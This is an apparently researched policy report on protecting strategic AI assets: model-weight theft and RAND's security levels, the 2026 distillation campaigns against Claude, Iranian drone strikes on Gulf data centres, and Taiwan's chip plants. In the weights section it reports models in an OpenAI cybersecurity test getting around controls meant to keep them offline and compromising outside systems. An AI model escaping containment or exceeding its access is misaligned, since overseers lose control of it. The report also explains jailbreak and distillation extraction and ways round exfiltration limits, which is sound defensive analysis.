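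Ballistic missiles also fly without a crew, but they arrive within about half an hour and nobody can seize one on the way. Published estimates give the Poseidon a range of around 10,000 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take just over four days to travel that far, and it could break down, lose its way or sink somewhere a rival could reach. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a Soviet submarine, a lesser prize, from a depth of nearly 5,000 metres.

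Locking such a weapon is difficult because each way of unlocking it has a drawback. If the crew unlocks it before launch, an armed nuclear weapon travels alone for four days. If it unlocks on a radio command, it has to come close to the surface to receive the signal, because even very low-frequency radio penetrates only a few tens of metres of seawater, and a missed message makes it useless. If it unlocks itself on reaching its target, the unlocking depends on its navigation and on the software that determines whether it has arrived. Russia has not said which method it chose.

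Russia justifies the weapon by arguing that American missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike but could not stop a drone in deep water. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that states which doubt their ability to strike back have the most reason to accept the risks of uncrewed nuclear weapons. American commanders, whose arsenal is more secure, have been less interested. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he much preferred to have a pilot on board for nuclear missions, although designers were leaving open the possibility of an uncrewed B-21 bomber.

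In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise and still launch a nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicle, because a human would have made the decision four days before it arrived. The Senate committee's bill goes further because it would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or *detonate* a nuclear weapon. Under that wording, the United States could not send a vehicle out of port and let an AI model decide later whether to detonate it. Neither the bill nor the agreement between Biden and Xi would bind Russia.

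## Stealing a frontier model: weights and distillation

A rival can copy a frontier AI model by stealing its weights or by training another model on its answers (distillation). It cannot get one from a crashed drone, because the most capable models run on servers in data centres.

A frontier model may be the most valuable AI asset a state can lose, because one file holds the result of most of its developer's spending. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Training runs have since become more expensive, and *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026) puts them at hundreds of millions of dollars.

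### How long two terabytes take to leave

The two terabytes of a trillion-weight model come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If a thief can send out *r* bits a second, the theft takes

*t* = 1.6 × 10¹³ / *r*

Copying two terabytes of model weights takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit per second, it takes about 185 days. The thief would have to go unnoticed for that whole time, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model.

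The size of the weights is a reason to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The answers customers pay for are tiny by comparison, so a connection far too slow to copy the weights can still carry normal business. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so one megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, enough for 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second.

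The limit is weaker if the developer has many such connections, because a thief who controls a thousand of them at once would again need only 4.4 hours. The thief can also round each weight to half a byte, which usually lowers the model's quality only a little and cuts the 185 days to 46. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

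### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals who attack whatever is easy | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
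| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Checks on insiders, access to the weights only through restricted software |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over a hundred a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even while the model runs |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

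The limits on outgoing data at level four have to be in hardware because an intruder who controls a computer can switch off a limit in its software.

RAND also listed 38 routes to the weights. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. The list ends up a long way from computing, with armed break-ins and military takeover. Strong defences on one route do nothing for the others. Suppose that each of the 38 gives a determined attacker an independent 2 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one works is

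1 − 0.98³⁸ ≈ 54%

Closing one route completely lowers this only to 53 per cent, so a developer has to improve almost everything at once. Even then, a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server can undo the whole effort.

The upper levels are informed guesses. RAND's 32 interviewees largely agreed about levels one and two, but some believed level three would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because states do not make their best hackers available for tests. RAND concluded in 2024 that level five was not yet possible and that developing the missing measures might take around five years.

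### Where the developers stand

No leading developer is publicly known to have reached level five on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced security measures that included limits on outgoing data, but designed them mainly against non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework borrowed RAND's scale, and in 2025 its recommendations went no higher than level four. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, so either could have reached a higher level since then.

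An incident in July 2026 suggests that isolating a network is still hard, even for a company that is trying to do it. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, cites OpenAI's admission that, during a cybersecurity test, some of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nothing indicates that the models could have reached any weights, but the incident is relevant because level five depends on a network that nothing can get out of.

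Selling access to a model also conflicts with isolating its weights. Level five keeps weights on an isolated network except when they are serving customers, which a commercial model does for most of its working life. CNAS notes that customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud send their requests to Amazon rather than Anthropic. Each cloud company that runs a model gives attackers another set of staff, buildings and suppliers to target.

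RAND expected that reaching level five would require help from the national security agencies. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI ordered some of that help, directing officials, including the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models (Government Executive, 2026). The order suggests that this work was unfinished in mid-2026.

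Attackers have become more capable since RAND estimated what each class of them could do. Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and an opportunistic criminal with one may now be able to do what only a syndicate could in 2024. Developers have the same tools, generally sooner, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that they haven't found and fixed.

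### Ideas are harder to lock up than weights

A rival could also steal the methods for building a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over *m* months, the saving is a factor of

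2^(*m*/8)

A thief who obtained two years' worth of ideas would need only an eighth of the computing power for the same result. That would be a large gain for China, because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. The gain would be smaller in practice, since Chinese researchers discover and publish many good ideas themselves.

Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Many insights are also short. A hundred-character sentence passes through a one-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second, so limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from sending them out. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker.

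The main defence is compartmentalization, in which each employee knows only part of the whole. Stricter versions would add government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Researchers get ideas from talking to each other, so a laboratory that prevents this may make fewer valuable discoveries.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents did not include a model's weights.

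### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher, and it doesn't require a break-in. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

The student's developer first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software. It sends them to the teacher in large numbers, collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each answer, token by token, by adjusting the student's weights *w* to reduce the error

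*E*(*w*) = −Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁; *w*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives that token. A token adds about 3.0 to the error if the student gives it a probability of 5 per cent, but only about 0.7 at 50 per cent. Over billions of tokens, the student becomes increasingly likely to answer as the teacher would.

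CNAS describes other uses for a teacher model. The teacher can write new practice problems and remove errors from training data. It can also write out its reasoning step by step, which teaches the student more than a bare answer does, so many American developers hide their models' reasoning. Finally, the teacher can grade the student's repeated attempts at a difficult task. Training then reinforces whatever the student did in the better attempts, so the student learns from its own work rather than only imitating the teacher.

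An outsider learns less from each answer than the owner would, because the outsider usually sees only the tokens the teacher produced. The owner can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token.

### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

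| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, image recognition | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | 120–325 billion |

The last column is a rough calculation based on an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by CNAS, that the three campaigns together yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. It assumes that exchanges were equally long in all three.

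CNAS says that even a third of that total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model. Epoch AI, a research institute, put that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of the total is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. MiniMax had a much larger share of the exchanges than DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 1 per cent, probably fewer tokens than R1's own data for that stage.

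Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The same month, however, OpenAI also told a House committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026), and Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming anyone.

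A larger campaign followed. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports on a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a limit on each account would have caught very little.

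The accounts come from a well-developed trade. CNAS describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. They mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' questions about translation and code. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. Cloud companies also make distillation harder to detect by promising customers not to show their prompts to the model's developer.

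Limits on outgoing data don't help either, because the developer sells the model's answers. At four bytes each, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens come to between 0.6 and 1.6 terabytes of text. That is not far short of the 2 terabytes that a trillion-weight model takes up, and much of it left through the developer's ordinary service.

### What a distilled copy lacks

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
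|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | The whole model | An imitation of the skills it asked about |
| Does the thief need a good model already? | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | Those trained into the weights, which the thief can train away | Mostly absent, unless the answers taught them |
| Can the thief calculate how to fool the original? | Yes, exactly | Only roughly, by attacking the student instead |
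| What the developer can see | Perhaps nothing | Every prompt, though not always who sent it |

How well distillation works depends on how good the student model already is. Moonshot has said it trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens before refining it. By the estimate above, it took at most about 0.5 per cent as many tokens from Claude in the February campaign. Those tokens may be unusually valuable, since they come from a better model and concentrate on difficult skills, but they cannot replace the rest of the training. Distillation also captures only what the teacher model could do when its outputs were collected, so the distiller has to collect more whenever the teacher improves.

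How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is unknown. At half a cent per thousand tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $2 million. Even ten times that would be small beside a training run of several hundred million dollars, so a sensible company might pay it for a slight improvement. This weakens CNAS's argument that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not working for them. CNAS has better evidence in Epoch AI's finding that distillation raised the scores of publicly available models on particular tests. It also admits that a proper answer would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

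A state that steals a model's weights or distils the model still needs chips to run its copy. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of seven of Nvidia's recent GB300-generation processors, so almost any state could run one copy. But running thousands of copies as hackers or analysts requires a data centre.

### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued memorandum NSTM-4 to government departments. The memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) to extract the abilities of American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It named no companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage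 to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the originals but warned that their makers can sell them for less and strip out the safeguards. He promised that the government would share what it knew with American developers.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. It would have the State Department assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without opposition on 22 April, a week after its introduction, and that vote is its last confirmed step. On 15 November,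 Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

CNAS supports H.R. 8283, which would push the government to consider distillers for the Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. But CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not count answering a query as an export, so an American company might legally keep serving a listed firm. CNAS wants a presidential order and a second law to close this gap, and wants the NSA to help identify who is behind the distillers' accounts.

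It also proposes that developers share fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that they can spot a campaign spread over several companies without showing each other their customers' text. Distillers send thousands of variations of their prompts, and changing one word completely changes an ordinary digital fingerprint. The scheme would therefore need fingerprints that are similar for similar prompts, which would also produce more false alarms.

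### Whether "theft" is the right word

In July the dispute turned to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model whose 2.8 trillion weights anyone can download. On 22 July Kratsios claimed that the company had distilled Anthropic's new Fable model to build it, using an internal platform that switched between ways of getting access. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Researchers in several countries objected to the lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

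China's official Science and Technology Daily called the American claim amateurish in the title of its reply, *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026). The newspaper argued that nobody gets top marks by copying homework, and said K3 ranked third in the world on one broad index of ability and second on another. It cited Moonshot's detailed technical report, which describes a new internal design that made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. It also accused Washington of posing as a victim before imposing sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened within hours of Kratsios's post.

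The new design is good evidence that Moonshot's engineers are skilled, but it doesn't disprove Kratsios's claim. A company can invent a better architecture and still refine the finished model on answers from a competitor's model. Fable was so recent that its answers could probably have affected only the last stage of K3's training. The public evidence is much stronger for Moonshot's innovations than for Kratsios's claim.

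Critics also dispute the word "theft". The owner still has its model, the distiller paid for at least some of the answers, and American copyright generally does not protect text that a machine wrote on its own. Johnson adds that the American companies trained their own models largely on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment, and are defending lawsuits over it. A Taiwanese report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), describes the legal objection that H.R. 8283 relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. Critics would prefer a bill that lists only those who commit both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and that requires a public summary of the evidence against anyone listed.

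The distillation Anthropic describes is closer to fraud than to theft, because the clearest wrong is the use of false accounts, which would be wrong whatever their purpose. CNAS thinks the false accounts may well be crimes under existing American law. The distinction affects what a government can justify in response, since a state loses a secret when a rival takes its model's weights, but mostly loses control over who its companies sell to when they sell answers to disguised customers.

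### What has reached the Chinese military

Anthropic says that DeepSeek queried Claude to train its own models. The Chinese armed forces' use of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers is well documented. CNAS cites a report that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

The claim that abilities taken from Claude made any difference to a Chinese military system is an inference. The report about Unit 61716 dates from August 2025, six months before Anthropic disclosed the campaigns, and nobody has shown that the model in that system had learned from Claude. DeepSeek's campaign was also by far the smallest of the three. Anthropic says that foreign laboratories can put distilled abilities to military use, but it does not claim to have observed this. CNAS likewise warns that better Chinese models would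 help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which broke into American infrastructure, without claiming that these hackers have used a distilled model.

The inference is still reasonable. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all publish the weights of their models, so the Chinese military can download them like anyone else. If distillation made those models better at coding, it probably also made them better at finding flaws in other people's code. It is not publicly known how large that improvement is or whether a military unit has put it to use.

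### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The two best-known leaks had more ordinary causes. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model.

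The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep quiet. RAND reports that skilled intruders typically remain undiscovered for years. Officials it interviewed said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

The distillation campaigns are a little more informative, because a company that had Claude's weights on its own computers could query the model as often as it liked and would have little reason to create 25,000 fake accounts. The four Chinese companies therefore probably did not have the weights in the first half of 2026. The campaigns are weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might well keep a stolen model to themselves because each company that used it would give the Americans another chance to discover the theft.

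## Strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026: assets that cannot be moved

A copied model needs chips to run on, and the largest collections of them are in data centres, which their owners cannot hide or move. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also came down near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before.

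The strikes show how a large computing site fails under attack, which helps in judging what an army could gain by occupying one. However, Iran did not try to seize the data centres, and nobody has shown that they ran any military AI, so they may not have been AI-controlled assets, let alone strategic ones.

### What Amazon confirmed

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, first blamed the trouble in the UAE on "objects" that had caused sparks and fire. On 2 March it attributed the damage in both countries to drones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used against the fires caused further damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Several services were still down on 11 March, according to *Data centres are the new target in modern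 warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026).

AWS had planned for disasters, but not for drone strikes. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, explains that each AWS region has at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others take over its work. If each zone has a one in a thousand chance of being knocked out by an accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a billion. That calculation doesn't apply to drone strikes, because an enemy can aim at each zone in turn.

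In April the disruption of a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS said most customers had already re-established themselves in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). A few cheap drones had therefore put a cloud region out of action for more than six months, but most of the work done there had moved elsewhere.

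### What Iran claimed and what analysts infer

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Revolutionary Guards had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). This is an unusual reason for a strike. The Guards may have hoped to see which enemy systems faltered afterwards, but they have not reported finding any.

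On 31 March the Guards made their threats more specific, naming 18 companies whose facilities they would attack in return for assassinations in Iran and setting a deadline of 8 p.m. the next day. The list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir and the Emirati AI company G42. Amazon was not on the list, but a drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the day after. The Guards also threatened in a video the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

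It is not known whether American forces used the damaged sites. They do use AWS. Kahn reports that they run Claude on it for some intelligence work, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it hosts the Maven targeting system. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorizes an exception. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

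Just Security argues that if armed forces did use the sites, they more likely ran AI there than stored data, because distance causes delay. This is a weak reason for language models. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from the Gulf to Virginia and back, some 22,000 kilometres, takes at least 0.11 seconds. Cables follow a longer route, which might double that. A fifth of a second matters in a drone's final dive, but hardly matters to an analyst waiting several seconds for a written answer. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, told Desmarais that the sites were very likely purely civilian, and the public evidence tends to support him.

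RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the data centres were running, since cloud companies don't publish where they keep each customer's work. It infers three motives: to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to affect or learn about military capabilities, and to disrupt daily life. The Georgia Tech article suggests a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit data centres because they were easy to hit, being big, fragile and without air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the two countries, and some of those that got through also hit airports and hotels. The later threats show that the Guards had come to value data centres as targets, but they may not yet have done so on 1 March.

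### When a data centre becomes a military objective

The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. This test binds Iran and the United States as customary law, although neither is a party to the protocol.

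Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make every Amazon building a lawful target. The building itself must serve the armed forces or be intended to, and destroying it must give the attacker a definite advantage. A building that stores intelligence or runs a targeting model easily meets the first condition. Backups complicate the second. Just Security argues that destroying one of several copies still gives a definite advantage, though a smaller one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise says that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups.

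A data centre that serves both a bank and an army is a harder case. On the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a military objective, but an attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about what counts as harm. If an army used 5 per cent of the servers in a building, the United States and Israel would not count damage to the other 95 per cent separately, because an attacker cannot bomb one rack and spare the next. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Under both views, foreseeable deaths count, for example if a hospital lost a vital system, but the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working does not.

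Lawyers disagree about the strikes. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes and argue that they might still have been unlawful even if the military had really been using the data centres, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centres supporting military AI may in some circumstances be military objectives. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says data centres should not be considered lawful targets, while scholars told The Intercept (2026) that a cloud service an army relies on can become one. A primer from Just Security rejects both the idea that civilian use always protects a facility and the idea that any military link makes it a lawful target.

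Iran's explanation, that it struck the data centres to find out what they did, is the best argument against the strikes' legality. An attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is, so the strikes look unlawful whatever was on the servers. Calling them war crimes would also require evidence of what the people who ordered them knew and intended. The same test applies to the missile, apparently American or Israeli, that hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March.

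States can reduce the danger by keeping military work out of civilian buildings. Moffet and Travers think the law already requires this, just as it forbids putting a munitions factory in a residential area. But states only have to do what is feasible, and some armies say their own systems cannot match the commercial cloud. Amazon does sell the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres, but using them would let an enemy know exactly what to target.

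### What an occupier would gain

The legal test covers capture as well as destruction, but no army is publicly known to have captured a large AI data centre. An invader would have to fight its way to the site, which would give the owner hours or days of warning. A host government that changed sides would already control the power supply, the roads and some of the staff, and could prepare in secret.

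| Prize | What an occupier could do with it | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Use them on site or take them home | Power, cooling, spare parts and specialists |
| Stored models | Copy, run and retrain them | Encryption, if the keys are elsewhere |
| Running systems | Read customers' data or alter the answers they get | The owner can cut the site off and serve customers from elsewhere |

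The chips are the surest gain from seizing a data centre, and they are easier to move than the building. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and costs some $3 million to $4 million. At that rate, 35,000 chips would fill 486 racks, worth at least $1.5 billion and weighing about 680 tonnes, or 34 lorryloads. They would be worth even more to China, which cannot legally buy them. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

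But those racks draw about 68 megawatts before cooling, and one rack gives off enough heat to warm a tonne of water by two degrees a minute. They also break down often. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips of an earlier type, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 35,000 chips would have about 17 interruptions a day. An occupier without Nvidia's spare parts could strip some racks to repair others, but its supply of working chips would shrink.

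Stored models could be worth more than the chips, but a captured disk is useless if the owner has encrypted the weights and keeps the keys in another country. As on a drone, the exposed copy is the decrypted one in a running machine's memory. Some newer processors shield this copy even from the server's operators, but the protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that such protections rely on.

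The owner therefore has to act before the occupier's engineers reach a server that is still running. It could require each server to fetch a new key every hour, so that a site cut off from headquarters would stop within the hour. But an enemy could then shut the site down by cutting its cables, much as jamming can disable a drone that needs a regular signal. The hourly key also would not stop a host government from copying the weights before it openly changed sides.

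Running systems lose their value to an occupier fastest, because the owner can cut off a captured site within minutes. That would stop the occupier from reading military queries or feeding false answers to people who trust the system. In March AWS was already advising customers to send their traffic elsewhere. Only a host that kept its access secret could exploit a running system for long.

The occupier would also need people to run the data centre. Local technicians can replace a pump or a cable, but many engineers who understand the software work in other countries. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from forcing civilians to do work that would involve them in military operations. An occupier might ignore this rule, but it would then depend on reluctant engineers, who can do a lot of damage with one command.

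### American terms for Gulf sites

The United States has attached conditions to AI sites in the Gulf mainly to keep China out. Before Microsoft could supply advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, the Biden administration required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms, according to CEPA, an American think tank. CEPA doubted that the agency responsible had enough staff to enforce such rules. The Trump administration agreed a wider framework in May 2025, when the US and UAE presidents unveiled a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with G42 as the lead builder (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. It also made the November 2025 chip sales conditional on security and reporting requirements.

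Despite the Iranian strikes, the United States relaxed its export controls on the UAE on 10 July 2026, partly in return for Emirati help in the war, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the Emirati government and approved companies "license-free access" to advanced computing equipment. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that these companies include G42, Amazon and xAI. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs cautions that the licensing rules remain in force and that the exceptions cover only recipients the American government has approved by name. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in exchange.

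Under a rule of 19 November, a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever they log in from (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

These terms deal with smuggled chips and disguised customers, which are more likely than an invasion. They would help less if the host changed sides. Washington could stop further deliveries, and American operators could withhold keys and updates, but nobody could take back the chips already there. The stakes will rise as the sites grow. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That much computing in one place could well be a strategic asset, and it would be within easy range of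 Iranian drones.

### Why denial is easier than seizure

A captured data centre is useful only if everything it needs works at once, whereas an attacker who wants to deny it to the owner has to break just one of those things. Suppose that an occupier needs six: an intact building, power, cooling, keys, spare parts and staff. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance of securing each, its chance of securing all six is

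0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

The owner can lower this further by withholding the keys or the parts, and either side can bomb the cooling units, which stand outside. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who pointed out that losing part of its cooling is enough to shut a data centre down completely.

Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 shows that seizing an asset can deprive its owner of its output without the captor gaining that output. Russian troops took the site largely intact and kept many of its workers, but its last working reactor stopped generating that September, and the plant supplied no electricity to Russia for at least the next three years. Ukraine lost about a fifth of its pre-war electricity supply.

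Denial also has limits, because destroying a data centre does not destroy a model that also runs on another continent. RUSI notes that cloud work can move between regions almost without interruption. UNIDIR warns that an attacker determined to stop that work might have to strike sites in neutral countries, which would spread the war. A chip plant is a better target in this respect because its work could move to very few other places.

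### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI processors, and does most of this work in Taiwan. Its plants are strategic assets, though not AI-controlled ones, because the leading AI companies depend on them and China claims the island.

The most advanced chip plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is about the size of a bus, costs some $200 million and needs frequent maintenance. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Neither company has explained how this would work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because a plant cut off from its foreign suppliers of materials,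 chemicals, parts and software would stop working.

Others have proposed destroying the plants. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, argued that Taiwan should warn that it would destroy TSMC's facilities as soon as an invasion began, so that China could not hope to gain them. In 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton mentioned an idea in circulation that the United States would destroy them, but he did not present it as his own recommendation. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that this would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

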